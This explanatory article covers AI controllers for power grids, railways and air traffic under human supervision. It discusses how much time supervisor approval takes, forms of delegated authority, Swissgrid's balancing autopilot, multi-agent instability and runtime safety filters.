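# Explainable autonomous control of critical infrastructure under human supervision

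## Infrastructure control and the supervisor's job

In explainable autonomous control of critical infrastructure, an automatic system, called the controller, chooses or carries out control actions in power grids, air traffic, railways and industrial plants, and gives the people in charge the reasons for those actions. The supervisor, or operator, is the trained person who remains responsible for the network while the controller works. Automation is old in this field, where equipment has disconnected faulty power lines without anyone's approval for generations. But software built with machine learning now proposes, and in some places carries out, decisions that engineers used to reach through experience and simulation.

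Power grids make the clearest starting point, because they combine events too fast for any person with decisions that engineers prepare hours ahead.

### Control loops and their speeds

Each of these networks is controlled in a loop. Sensors measure the state of the network, a person or machine compares the measurement with the desired value, and an actuator such as a circuit breaker, valve or railway signal changes something. Then the sensors measure again. In a grid, the sensors record voltages, currents and switch positions, and a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) carries these readings to a control room and commands back. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) likens SCADA to a central nervous system, but describes the people in the control rooms as the backbone of grid operation.

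The fastest control loops protect equipment. If a tree touches a high-voltage line, a relay in the substation detects the surge of current and opens the circuit breakers, typically within about a tenth of a second. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485*, the EU's rulebook for high-voltage grids, requires every transmission company (the firm that runs such a grid) to operate protection that automatically keeps a disturbance from spreading.

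Balancing generation and consumption is slower. The two have to match at every moment, and the grid's frequency, 50 hertz in Europe, rises when there is too much generation and falls when there is too little. Swissgrid (2024), the Swiss transmission company, keeps three reserves to correct it. Power plants release the first by themselves, much as cruise control holds a car's speed. APG, the Austrian transmission company, wants this reserve at full strength within 30 seconds of a large deviation and available for at least half an hour. An automatic signal from Swissgrid calls up the second reserve within minutes. Only the third, which follows after about a quarter of an hour, needs an operator in the control room to activate it. The frequency can therefore recover from a power station failure before a supervisor makes any decision.

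Planning covers the hours and days ahead. Electricity traders submit schedules, which Swissgrid's operators check for balance. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes how operators in France use a day-ahead outlook and then forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours. Operators need this lead time because, although switching a line takes moments, starting a power station can take hours.

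The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 shows where a person fits among these loops. Spain and Portugal lost their mainland power systems at 12:33. The expert panel report *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E (the association of European transmission companies), traces the collapse to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections, which pushed voltages up and led to further disconnections. Small oscillations had appeared from about 12:03, and operators had responded with measures that included cutting exports to France, according to the trade journal Power Peak Digest. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, another trade publication. Operators therefore had about half an hour to act on the warning signs and almost no chance to intervene once the cascade began.

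### What the operators decide

A grid operator must balance the total amount of power, but controlling where it flows is often harder. A line heats up and sags as its current rises, so every line has a rated load. A line or transformer is congested when it carries, or is forecast to carry, more than its rated load. If nobody relieves the congestion, protective equipment may disconnect the line, which immediately shifts its power to neighbouring lines and may overload them too.

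A change that relieves congestion is a remedial action. The EU regulation lists many, including altering the connections inside a substation (the grid's topology), adjusting transformers, shifting output from one plant to another, and, when the grid is already under strain, cutting off some consumers. It requires the company to choose the most effective and economical action, wait as long as is safe, and weigh the risk that the action itself goes wrong.

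Operators must also guard against failures that have not happened, and this preparation makes up much of their work when the control room looks calm. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generating unit. Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, are both carrying 60 MW. If one fails, the other must carry about 120 MW, so the pair fails the N-1 test unless the surviving line can bear the excess for a few minutes and the operator has a remedial action ready that works within that time. Every transmission company in the EU must simulate the failures on its contingency list at least once every 15 minutes.

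*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers and staff of grid, rail and air traffic organisations, reports that grid engineers mostly explore remedial actions by hand and check them in a simulator. Each action has a decision deadline, the last moment at which it can start and still prevent the harm. This deadline is the time of the harm minus the time the action takes to work. If a line will overload at 14:20 and a plant needs 15 minutes to reduce its output, the plant has to start by 14:05.

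A railway dispatcher manages a dense timetable that delays, defects and short-notice repairs repeatedly disrupt. The dispatcher can change a train's speed, route or platform, but each change can delay other trains far away and much later, so part of the job is deciding which trains run late. After an accident, the dispatcher has to decide within minutes, while a temporary obstruction may leave a few hours.

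An air traffic controller gives pilots headings, heights and speeds to keep aircraft safely apart in one block of airspace, called a sector. A senior colleague, whose job title is also supervisor, decides when to split a busy sector in two or merge two quiet ones, depending on the traffic and who is available. The supervisor plans some of these changes an hour or two ahead, for example before a military exercise, and makes others within minutes, when a colleague falls ill or a neighbouring sector fills up. Mussi and colleagues found no integrated tool for this task, with the information spread across several platforms.

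### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented and simpler than a real grid's. A line is rated for 400 MW but is forecast to carry 460 MW in 20 minutes, so the operator has to take 60 MW off it. Lowering the output of either of two power plants would help, but the load on the line would fall by only part of the reduction, because electricity from a plant spreads over every available path. Another plant also has to make up the lost power, and the figures for relief and cost include the effects of that replacement.

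| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Relief of the line per MW of reduction | 0.6 MW | 0.25 MW |
| Cost of the reduction | 80 euros per MWh | 30 euros per MWh |
| Reduction that removes the overload without the other plant | 100 MW | 240 MW |
| Cost per hour of that reduction | 8,000 euros | 7,200 euros |

Using plant B costs 800 euros an hour less, but its output would have to fall by 240 MW, more than twice the change needed at plant A, assuming it can fall that much. An experienced operator might well pay extra for the smaller change at plant A.

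### Rules, optimisation and learning

Controllers reach such choices by different methods. A rule-based controller follows fixed instructions that an engineer wrote. For example, the rule "If the line will overload, lower the output of the plant with the strongest effect on it" here cuts plant A's output by 100 MW. Relays and the automatic reserves work this way. Their behaviour is easy to predict, but they do nothing useful in situations their rules do not cover.

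An optimiser starts from a model of the grid, a quantity to minimise and a set of limits. If *a* and *b* are the reductions at plants A and B in MW, it minimises the hourly cost 80*a* + 30*b* while keeping 0.6*a* + 0.25*b* at 60 or more. One megawatt of relief costs about 133 euros an hour from plant A (80 ÷ 0.6) and 120 from plant B (30 ÷ 0.25), so the optimiser takes all 240 MW from B. The result won't reflect the risk of large movements at B unless someone has included it in the model.

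A learned controller acquires its behaviour from data or practice. The usual method for grid control is reinforcement learning, in which a program acts repeatedly in a simulated grid and receives a numerical reward after each step, for instance when every line stays within its rating. Training adjusts the program until it tends to choose actions that lead to a high total reward over time. The trained program, called a policy, chooses an action directly from the state of the grid, without a new search. In the invented case, it might leave both plants alone and propose different connections in a substation, which would send part of the power along another route.

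Much of the research aims at this kind of switching. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys the methods, and *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) is a more recent example. Reinforcement learning is attractive because the number of possible actions grows with the size of the grid, and because it deals directly with sequences of decisions in which each action affects what is possible later. Marot and colleagues complained in 2020 that existing tools examined one snapshot at a time, so operators had to work out the long-term consequences alone.

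There are two serious reservations about using reinforcement learning to control a grid. Mussi and colleagues note that it struggles on large networks. The second is that a policy that earns a high reward in training is good only on average. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that grid operators must keep supply equal to demand, keep flows and voltages within limits, and keep the system stable after any credible failure. A policy that breaks one of these conditions once in ten thousand decisions may still have an excellent average reward.

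### Recommending and acting

Any of these controllers can either recommend an action or carry it out. With a human in the loop, the action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the controller acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. There are many grades of authority in between, such as a controller that acts unless someone objects in time. A protective relay fits none of these arrangements because it finishes acting before a person could object.

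*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes GAIA, a language-model assistant for grid dispatchers, as explicitly advisory, with the dispatcher making the final decision. Railways are exploring both advisory systems and systems that act on their own. In the first arrangement, an assistant and a dispatcher test each other's proposals. In the second, software detects a conflict between trains, then chooses and executes a solution, and supervisors review the system's performance and adjust settings such as train priorities.

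In *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022), who come mostly from transmission companies and research institutes, would keep operator confirmation for an automated controller's non-trivial decisions because it helps operators stay aware of the system. They would consider dropping it where a response has to be fast or where an automated process consistently produces the expected result. The speed argument is hard to dispute, but a good record is weaker support because it mostly reflects ordinary days, and supervisors matter most on unusual ones.

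Approval alone is not control. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention that reduces risk. They stress that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have the means to change it. People who are given the responsibility without these provide only an illusion of control.

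### Why operators want AI, and reasons with it

Wind and solar output changes with the weather, and the new plants are often in mountains or near coasts, at the edges of grids designed to carry steady power from large stations to cities. New lines meet public resistance. According to Marot and colleagues (2022), grids therefore run closer to their limits with less certainty about the next few hours, which causes more congestion. Upgraded equipment also sends more alarms to the control room. Marot and colleagues judge that operators could cope with up to about ten separate applications, and that more would be impractical. Much routine work is already automatic, including generator dispatch and the reconnection of lines after brief faults. Operators still do the work that demands the most thought, which is planned switching, emergencies and outages that do not clear.

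In 2020, staff at RTE, the French transmission company, expected the volume of data to grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They wanted an assistant that would let operators use at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility and hold the growth in operating costs to a few percent where it might otherwise double. These were the company's ambitions, not measured results. Governments now want such tools too. Pralhad Joshi, India's renewable energy minister, told a conference that AI could identify congestion and get more out of existing lines, and that human oversight must stay central, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Govt looking at AI to improve grid management, enable predictive maintenance’*.

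The RTE researchers rejected a fully autonomous grid, arguing that only people can currently provide the coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanations it needs. But when the controller considers more data than a person can read, the responsible supervisor cannot repeat its work before the decision deadline. The usual proposed solution is to give the supervisor an explanation, which is information on why the controller chose this action and not another. Explanations are part of transparency, which is how much of the controller's state, intention and reasons the supervisor can see.

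Suppose the screen in the invented case shows only "lower plant B by 240 MW". A simulator can confirm that the line will then be within its rating, but not whether the controller took account of the faulty boiler that the plant's staff have just reported by telephone. If the screen also shows that B was the cheaper source of relief and that the controller assumed all 240 MW were available, the supervisor can see at once which assumption is wrong. The reasons also matter afterwards to investigators and to regulators, who have their own legal demands. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not work out later what information an AI system had used and why it had acted as it did.

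Some supporters of the proposal question whether explanations will keep people in charge. Mussi and colleagues worry that operators will trust a system too much and neglect a manual step the grid needs, and others fear that operators will gradually lose their skills. Mussi and colleagues also argue that simple explanations often fall short because operators have to take them on trust too. They would rather let operators question the system, try alternatives and learn its limits from experience. That is a sound aim for training and quiet hours, but when an overload is 20 minutes away and a plant needs most of that time to respond, an operator may have only a minute or two to explore.

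## Dividing authority by the time available

Human approval of a controller's action is useful only if there is time to approve the action and carry it out before harm occurs. The supervisor has to notice the proposal, read it and decide, and then the equipment needs time to respond. If this takes longer than the time available, requiring approval makes a power grid less safe, because a line overloads while the proposal waits.

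### The time test

In the invented case, a line will exceed its rating in 20 minutes. Suppose the supervisor takes 1 minute to notice the alert and 6 minutes to read the proposal and decide, and the power plant then takes 6 minutes to change its output. The line is safe after 13 minutes. The plant's 6 minutes put the decision deadline at minute 14, so the supervisor decides 7 minutes before it.

Suppose a second line raises the same kind of alert at the same moment. The supervisor decides the first case at minute 7 and the second at minute 13, and the second plant finishes at minute 19, one minute before the deadline. If there is a third case, the decision comes at minute 19 and the plant finishes at minute 25, five minutes too late. The supervisor worked as fast on the third case as on the first, so testing one case at a time would have missed the problem.

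If the warning time is *T*, the time to notice is *n*, the time to read and decide is *d*, and the time to carry out the action is *a*, one supervisor can handle at most (*T* − *n* − *a*) ÷ *d* simultaneous cases, rounded down. Here that is 13 ÷ 6, or two. Cutting the time to read and decide to 4 minutes would allow a third case, as would a warning of 25 minutes. But if the plant needs 15 minutes to respond, only 4 remain for reading and deciding, and a supervisor who takes 6 can't save any line.

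This sum is optimistic because it assumes the supervisor can start on the second case while the first plant is still responding. If the supervisor has to stay on the telephone until the plant has finished, the second case also ends at minute 25 and fails. Using a typical decision time in the sum would also be a mistake, since about half of all decisions take longer.

Reading explanations takes up the same minutes. One case leaves the supervisor 7 minutes to spare, enough to read a longer explanation and perhaps try an alternative. Two cases leave only 1 minute, so the supervisor has the least time to consider the controller's reasons on the busiest days.

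### Four forms of authority

When the steps do not fit in the time available, the organisation needs earlier warnings, more staff or a controller with more authority. It can grant that authority in several ways, which differ mainly in when the person decides.

The slowest method is to require the supervisor's approval before each action. A veto window is faster. The controller announces an action and carries it out unless someone objects in time. In the invented case, the window can stay open until minute 14. If three alerts arrive together, the supervisor spends minutes 1 to 7 on the first and 7 to 13 on the second, which leaves one minute for the third. All three plants respond in time, but the third action goes ahead almost unread, and the records show all three as actions to which nobody objected.

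Supervisors can approve a plan in advance, when they have more time to decide. For example, a supervisor might agree in the morning that the controller will cut plant A's output by 100 MW if the forecast flow on a certain line exceeds 400 MW. When the alert comes, the only delay is the 6 minutes the plant needs to respond. The weakness is that the supervisor's decision relies on an old forecast and doesn't account for later events, such as a boiler failing at noon.

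In the last form, action with later review, the controller chooses and acts by itself, and people examine the results afterwards. This is no slower than carrying out a plan approved in advance, but no one judges the particular action beforehand. The review can improve later decisions but does not undo the action, so this form suits actions that are small, frequent and easy to reverse.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, classifies AI applications similarly. At Level 1, the person makes every decision and carries out every action, while the software provides information (1A) or helps the person decide (1B). At Level 2, the software can select and carry out actions, but the person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. This level is divided into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). At Level 3, the software has full authority to decide and act, either with a person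 monitoring remotely (3A) or with nobody involved (3B). EASA considers that accountability stays as it is today at Levels 1 and 2 but needs to be reconsidered at Level 3.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the three modes of control used in AI4REALNET, a European research project on grids, railways and air traffic. In AI-assisted full human control, software gathers information and may suggest decisions, but people carry out every action. GridOptions, a grid congestion tool in a Dutch control room, works in this mode. In joint decision-making, people and software can each observe, decide and act, so both need to keep track of who is doing what. In full AI-based control, the software performs simple, self-contained tasks on its own and the operator decides how to combine them.

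The four forms of authority match these schemes only roughly, since neither of them turns on time.

| Form of authority | Three simultaneous alerts in the invented case | EASA level | AI4REALNET mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Third line overloads | 1B if the supervisor carries out the action, 2A if the controller does | AI-assisted human control, or joint decision-making |
| Veto window | All lines safe, third action almost unread | 2B | Joint decision-making |
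| Plan approved in advance | All lines safe at about minute 6 | 2B, or 3A if the supervisor only monitors remotely | Joint decision-making or full AI-based control |
| Action with later review | All lines safe at about minute 6 | 3A or 3B | Full AI-based control |

A supervisor may have the authority to override a system but too little time to use it. A Level 2 system with a ten-second veto window, for example, would let the supervisor override it at any time, but the supervisor could hardly finish reading the alert before the window closed. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. An applicant can answer part of that question with measurements by applying the time test.

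The AI4REALNET framework has a similar difficulty when decisions must be made fastest. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want full AI-based control to fall back to lower levels of automation when a fault occurs, so that people can intervene in detail. But if a company chose full AI control because there was no time for a person to approve actions, there may be no time for a manual fallback either. In that case, something else has to keep the network stable until a person is ready to take over.

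The framework's strongest advice is that designers should divide tasks afresh for each network and situation, since no single division fits every case. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also want to introduce authority gradually, trying more advanced modes with GridOptions only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

### From the day before to the last minutes

The right form of authority for a problem can change as the problem gets closer. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, studied this at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Operators thought aloud during two control room sessions, and their reasoning depended on both the time left and the reliability of the forecast. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time, but a change in the weather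 may move or remove the grid congestion. In the last minutes, the congestion is certain and they have almost no time to deal with it.

The study proposes a different way of working for each period. The day before, the operator explores possible plans. In the example, the controller shows four forecasts that predict congestion in different places and of different severity. The operator picks two that diverge, asks for a plan for each, and has the controller test each plan against the other forecast. If a plan works for both, the operator keeps it and waits, because it is too early to commit.

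During the day itself, the operator and the controller build a set of staggered plans. The operator fixes the configuration of one substation, asks the controller to optimise a second around it, checks the remaining congestion and repeats the process. Finally, the operator sets the system to recalculate with each new forecast and raise an alert when the plan's limits no longer hold.

In real time, after a line has failed, speed matters most. The operator checks the existing plans for that failure, then limits a new optimisation to the affected region and to less than five minutes. The controller returns a few options with their trade-offs, and the operator chooses one.

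The arrangement for the day itself fixes many of the problems with advance approval, because the approval lapses under stated conditions. But it helps with the failed boiler only if someone thought beforehand to include the plant's availability in those conditions.

The real-time arrangement looks tight. If the optimisation takes 5 minutes in the invented case, the steps take 1 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 18 of the 20 minutes. A second simultaneous case would miss its deadline of minute 14 even if both optimisations ran in parallel, because the supervisor would not decide it until minute 18. Koster and colleagues did not measure whether operators decide better or faster with their designs, so it is unclear whether staff could keep to such times.

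Computing time is a constraint elsewhere too. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that tools that search for better grid connections were partly in operation at 13 transmission companies. In most cases a support team runs the simulations and then advises the operators, which uses some of the time available before harm occurs. On a network the size of Britain's, the full calculation of power flows is about 18 times slower than a simplified one, and NESO judges it still too slow for planning within the day. Developers therefore search with the simplified calculation and check the result with the full one. The simplified calculation can find overloaded lines but does not calculate voltage, and a voltage problem brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids.

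### Events too fast for approval

ENTSO-E (2026) reports the findings of a 49-member panel that investigated the Iberian blackout. The panel's chairs were experts from two transmission companies that the blackout did not affect. The times below come from the report and from earlier accounts of the investigation. The last column shows the time left until the final link between the Iberian grid and France tripped.

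| 28 April 2025 | Event | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| About 09:00 | Voltage in Spain starts to vary more | About 3.5 hours |
| About 12:03 | Small oscillations appear | About 30 minutes |
| 12:32:57 | A loss of 355 MW of generation in Granada opens the final sequence | 26 seconds |
| 12:33:23 | Final link to France trips | None |

Variability rose during the morning, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Enlit World, an energy trade outlet, quotes the investigators as placing the separation at 12:33:23. A Spanish government committee put the complete collapse of voltage at 12:33:30, according to WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout*. By either time, the final sequence took about half a minute.

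In the invented case, noticing an alert took a full minute, so in the final half minute no one could have approved individual actions or used a veto window. Only equipment that acts by itself, or a machine-triggered plan that people had agreed on in advance, would have been fast enough. People could have approved individual actions only earlier, during the morning or the half hour of oscillations.

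The evidence suggests that more automatic action would not have saved the grid. The automatic systems acted fast enough, but some of them made matters worse. The investigators' first report listed the sudden loss of more than 2.5 GW of wind, solar and solar-thermal generation, according to Power Peak Digest, and linked some of these disconnections to protection systems. Voltage rose above 435 kV on a network that runs at 400 kV. A plant that disconnects because the voltage is too high protects its own equipment, but the loss can push the voltage higher for everyone else.

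Digital Substation sums up the final report as finding a systemic failure of voltage management, not a technology problem. People do this management well in advance, when they decide at what voltage a plant may disconnect and how much each plant must do to hold the voltage down. In an event that lasts half a minute, people can exercise authority only through those earlier decisions. The decisions were also harder to get right because Europe had never had a blackout from excessive voltage before, as ENTSO-E (2026) noted in its briefing on the report.

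### Swissgrid's Optimizer

The number of decisions, as well as their speed, can be a reason to remove human approval. At Swissgrid, operators had enough time for any single decision but not for all of them.

Swissgrid's most expensive reserve for correcting imbalances is the one activated by an automatic signal. Slower reserves cost less, but someone has to order them before the size of the imbalance is clear. Operators traditionally made that choice. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an account by Swissgrid's own communications staff, the operators had all the necessary data but often no time to analyse it during a busy shift.

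The Optimizer predicts the coming imbalance with a machine-learning model trained on two years of data, then uses an optimiser to find the cheapest mix of reserves to cover it. The idea came out of several master's theses. Work on a prototype began in November 2023, and in May 2024 Swissgrid put the tool into the control room to give operators advice they could follow or ignore.

Swissgrid's operators mostly ignored the tool. Some doubted that a machine could suddenly do better than people who had done the work for decades. Using it also took too much time, because operators had to compare each recommendation with the situation and then place the order, which added work during the hours when the analysis was most needed. Swissgrid brought a team of interns into the control room to help raise usage. After the teams agreed at a joint meeting to try an autopilot, Swissgrid converted the tool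 between January and May 2025, and it now orders the energy by itself.

This history casts doubt on the usual advice to start with recommendations and add authority as trust grows. Operators are meant to come to trust an advisory tool by using it, but they gain no experience with a tool they have no time to open. The interns got around this by spending their own time on the tool. Companies without spare staff may learn little from an advisory trial.

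According to Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a slide presentation for its market partners, the autopilot performs 96% of the activations of balancing energy. The company gives these figures for the operators and the autopilot:

| | Operators | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the imbalance forecast | 81 MW | 51 MW |
| Activations of the slower, cheaper reserves | 240 GW | 302 GW |
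| Activations of the fast, expensive reserve | 192 GW | 139 GW |
| Activations that correct an earlier one in the opposite direction | 51 GW | 56 GW |
| Projected annual cost | 256 million euros | 198 million euros |

The better forecast lets the autopilot order more of the cheap energy early. It has to correct itself slightly more often, but its mistakes cost less. The presentation describes this as a riskier but economically optimal path.

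The savings are probably real but smaller than the projected 58 million euros a year. Swissinfo reported 20 million euros saved in 2025. The autopilot ran for about eight months of that year, so a full year at the same rate would save about 30 million. Swissgrid (2026) also reports that its procurement costs fell from 684.5 to 462.6 million francs, but credits better purchasing processes as well as the AI. Activations of the fast reserve fell by 22% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, and Swissgrid (2026) attributes only part of this to the software. Solar forecasts also got better, and the largest shortfall or surplus in the Swiss grid fell from 1,400 MW in the first half of 2024 to 959 MW a year later. An easier year would make any controller look better, although the average imbalance stayed high.

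The remaining oversight consists mostly of reviewing the autopilot's actions afterward. Operators keep an overview of the grid, regularly check and classify the autopilot's results, and make the few activations that it does not. Swissgrid also lists dashboards, a weekly newsletter with performance data, joint training, and channels for reporting problems to the developers. These can reveal that the software is getting worse, but they do not give a person the chance to catch a bad forecast before the autopilot acts on it.

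That seems defensible here because a wrong order usually costs little and the other reserves can correct it within minutes. If the autopilot buys 50 MW too much, Swissgrid pays for the correction and customers keep their power. The argument would be much weaker for switching lines in a congested area, where one wrong action could overload another line.

It also depends on the future resembling the past. Since 1 January 2026, a new pricing rule has encouraged energy companies to help correct the grid's imbalance themselves. If the autopilot predicts a shortage of 100 MW and orders 100 MW, but the companies see the same shortage and add 60 MW of their own, the grid ends up with a surplus of 60 MW. Before the change, Swissgrid expected "fundamental challenges for the optimizer", because a model trained on two years of the old rules could not anticipate the companies' reaction. It proposed combining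 the existing model with another that learns from recent data. But operators who review results afterwards would discover an overshoot only once it had happened, so a rule change is a good time to return to closer supervision for a while.

### Many controllers on one grid

Approving actions one at a time does not help much when the trouble comes from several decision-makers reacting to one another. In an article on AI in the American grid, RAND, a research organisation, describes simulations in which the grid's performance began to slip as more of its operators used AI. The simulations come from a working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. The operators in that paper are firms that generate power and firms that buy it for their customers, not control-room staff.

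The simulation is a game in which each firm chooses how much power to produce or consume and earns a payoff that falls when total production and consumption do not match. The firms take turns at random, and some lose their connection and must keep their previous choice. A firm usually picks an option with a high payoff but occasionally picks a poor one. A single number measures the performance of the whole grid by combining consumer benefits, generation costs and a penalty for any mismatch. Its best possible value is close to zero, and worse outcomes are negative.

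Each version of the simulation gives firms with AI one advantage. In the version that caused trouble, they could consider every possible output, while firms without AI could only move a little from their current one. The simulations included from one to twelve firms with AI of each kind, with 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each setting. With few such firms, performance rose and stayed high. With more, it rose faster, but a growing share of runs then fell into a much worse state and seldom recovered.

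The size of the changes in output caused this. When a firm without AI picks a poor option, its output changes only slightly and the next firm can compensate. A firm with the full range of options may change its output so much that no single firm can compensate, and the next firm may also make a mistake.

The grid still settled into a stable state when AI instead let firms take more turns, lose their connection less often or choose the best option more reliably. When Tapia and colleagues restricted the firms with AI to small moves as well, the instability disappeared, but the grid settled at a level roughly 60 times further from zero than the average of the best runs. They suggest that a somewhat wider limit might recover some of this loss.

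The result is suggestive at most. The "AI" is only a wider range of options in a formula, and its occasional bad choices are built into that formula. The model has no lines that can overload and no cascading failures. The team also could not fully reproduce the earlier study it built on, and some of its baseline runs ended up in the bad state without any AI. In the model, firms without AI have too few options to respond to the others' unexpected moves. RAND's article describes these firms as struggling to make sense of the moves, but the model does not include any attempt to understand them.

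Still, the mechanism is plausible, and Swissgrid's concern that firms and a controller could overshoot by all correcting the same imbalance is a practical example. A supervisor who examined each proposal separately could find them all reasonable. RAND recommends human oversight, but the simulation includes no supervisors, so it offers no evidence on whether oversight would work. The researchers did test a limit on how far a controller may move in one step, which a safety filter can enforce without waiting for a person.

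## Safety limits that act without the supervisor

A safety filter is a simple component that sits between the controller and the equipment and alters or blocks any action that would break a limit people have set in advance. It checks every action without waiting for anyone. In the invented case, the supervisor needed six minutes to read a proposal and decide, but a filter needs only enough time for one calculation. Engineers can also check the filter's short program line by line, which they can't do with a neural network. As when approving a plan, people exercise their authority in advance, but here they approve a boundary and let the controller choose actions within it.

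### From proposal to permitted action

Suppose a learned controller proposes to raise the output of a power plant. The filter uses the latest measurements and a model of the grid to predict the grid's state at the time of the next decision. If the predicted state meets every limit, the action goes ahead unchanged.

If a proposed action violates the safety limits, the filter can look for the closest permitted action, which preserves as much of the controller's plan as the limits allow. It can also switch to a fallback controller, usually a plain, well-tested set of rules. Engineers need the fallback for cases where no small correction is enough, or where they have reason to distrust the learned controller altogether.

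### The barrier condition

The simplest test is whether the predicted flow on the line stays within its rating. That lets the controller use up the whole margin in a single step, with nothing left for surprises. A barrier condition limits how much of the remaining margin one step may use. If *h* is the margin, here 400 MW minus the flow on the line, the condition is

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *g*) × *h*(now)

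where *g* is a number above 0 and at most 1 that engineers choose beforehand. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the same condition to moving machines, where a smaller *g* keeps the machine further from the boundary.

If the line carries 380 MW, the margin is 20 MW. With *g* = 0.2, the next margin must be at least 16 MW, so the next flow may not exceed 384 MW. Suppose the controller requests a 15 MW increase at plant A. Each extra megawatt there puts 0.6 MW on the line, so the request would add 9 MW and take the flow to 389 MW. The filter divides the 4 MW still available by 0.6 and allows an increase of about 6.7 MW.

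If the controller keeps commanding more flow, the flow may rise to 387.2 MW in the next step and about 389.8 MW in the one after, approaching 400 MW without reaching it. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the short proof. Applying the condition *k* times leaves a margin of at least (1 − *g*)^*k* times the starting margin, which cannot be negative if the starting margin was not.

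| *g* | Highest permitted next flow | Largest permitted increase at plant A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 382 MW | 3.3 MW |
| 0.2 | 384 MW | 6.7 MW |
| 0.5 | 390 MW | 16.7 MW |
| 1 | 400 MW | 33.3 MW |

The right value of *g* depends on the length of a step. With *g* = 0.2, about half the margin can disappear in three steps, which take 15 minutes for a controller that acts every five minutes but 15 seconds for one that acts every five seconds.

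The prediction also has to include changes that the controller didn't cause. If rising demand will add 2 MW to the line, only 2 MW of room remains and the filter allows an increase of 3.3 MW at plant A. If demand will add 6 MW, the flow would reach 386 MW with no action, so the filter has to cut plant A by 3.3 MW even though the controller never proposed a cut. Whoever approves the limits also approves such actions.

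### What the filter can explain

The filter reduced the requested 15 MW to 6.7 MW because the line may carry at most 384 MW in the next step. Nothing else influenced the correction, and a supervisor could repeat the calculation with a pocket calculator.

The learned controller's reason for wanting 15 MW is much harder to state, because the number comes from many learned weights that have no individual meaning to an operator. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, call such decisions unintelligible to operators and treat explaining them as an open problem. The filter's message shows why the increase was no larger than 6.7 MW, but not why plant A's output should increase at all, and an action that meets every limit can still be expensive or pointless.

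When the filter leaves an action unchanged, the supervisor learns only that the action passed. With a good controller, nearly all actions pass.

### Limits on learned grid controllers

Researchers have tried enforcing limits during training as well as when the controller acts. Marzari and colleagues trained reinforcement learning controllers on a simulated grid with six substations, and counted a violation whenever a line exceeded 95% of its capacity. Their method records the states in which the controller acted unsafely and restarts some of the training from them. Across 50 runs per method, this made the controllers safer and raised their rewards.

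Training of this kind reduces violations but can't rule one out in any particular decision. A filter at the moment of action aims to do that, and Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one in Grid2Op, a grid simulator. The filter simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its limit. In the hardest test, a line on a small grid failed at the start of each run and the controller had to keep the grid going for 200 steps. The results are averages over 20 runs:

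| | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned controller with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The two-level controller first picks a general goal for the grid's connections, and a lower layer then carries it out.

The filter roughly tripled survival time, but peak loading still averaged 114%, even though Malik describes the limit as hard. The likely reason is that, according to the paper's appendix, the filter replaces a rejected action with no action, which doesn't help a line that a failure elsewhere has already overloaded. The main text instead describes a search for the nearest safe action, so it is unclear which version produced the results. In either case, the barrier guarantee applies only if the grid starts within its limits, and a sudden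 failure can put it outside them.

With the two-level controller, the filter rejected about one action in 800, so its short, exact reasons would have explained almost none of what that controller did. Malik suggests that the count of rejections is more useful as a sign of how well a controller fits its limits. A supervisor who saw the count rise would know that something had changed, even if nobody could say what the controller was trying to do.

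The evidence that filters improve performance is weaker on a bigger grid. There, the learned controller alone survived all 200 steps with a peak loading of 88%. The full system peaked at 87% and rejected 12.4 actions per run. This test doesn't support Malik's conclusion that learning alone is insufficient.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres are the best-known early use of these ideas in a working plant. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind moved from recommendations to direct control of the cooling in several data centres. The operators had found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, a complaint also made at Swissgrid.

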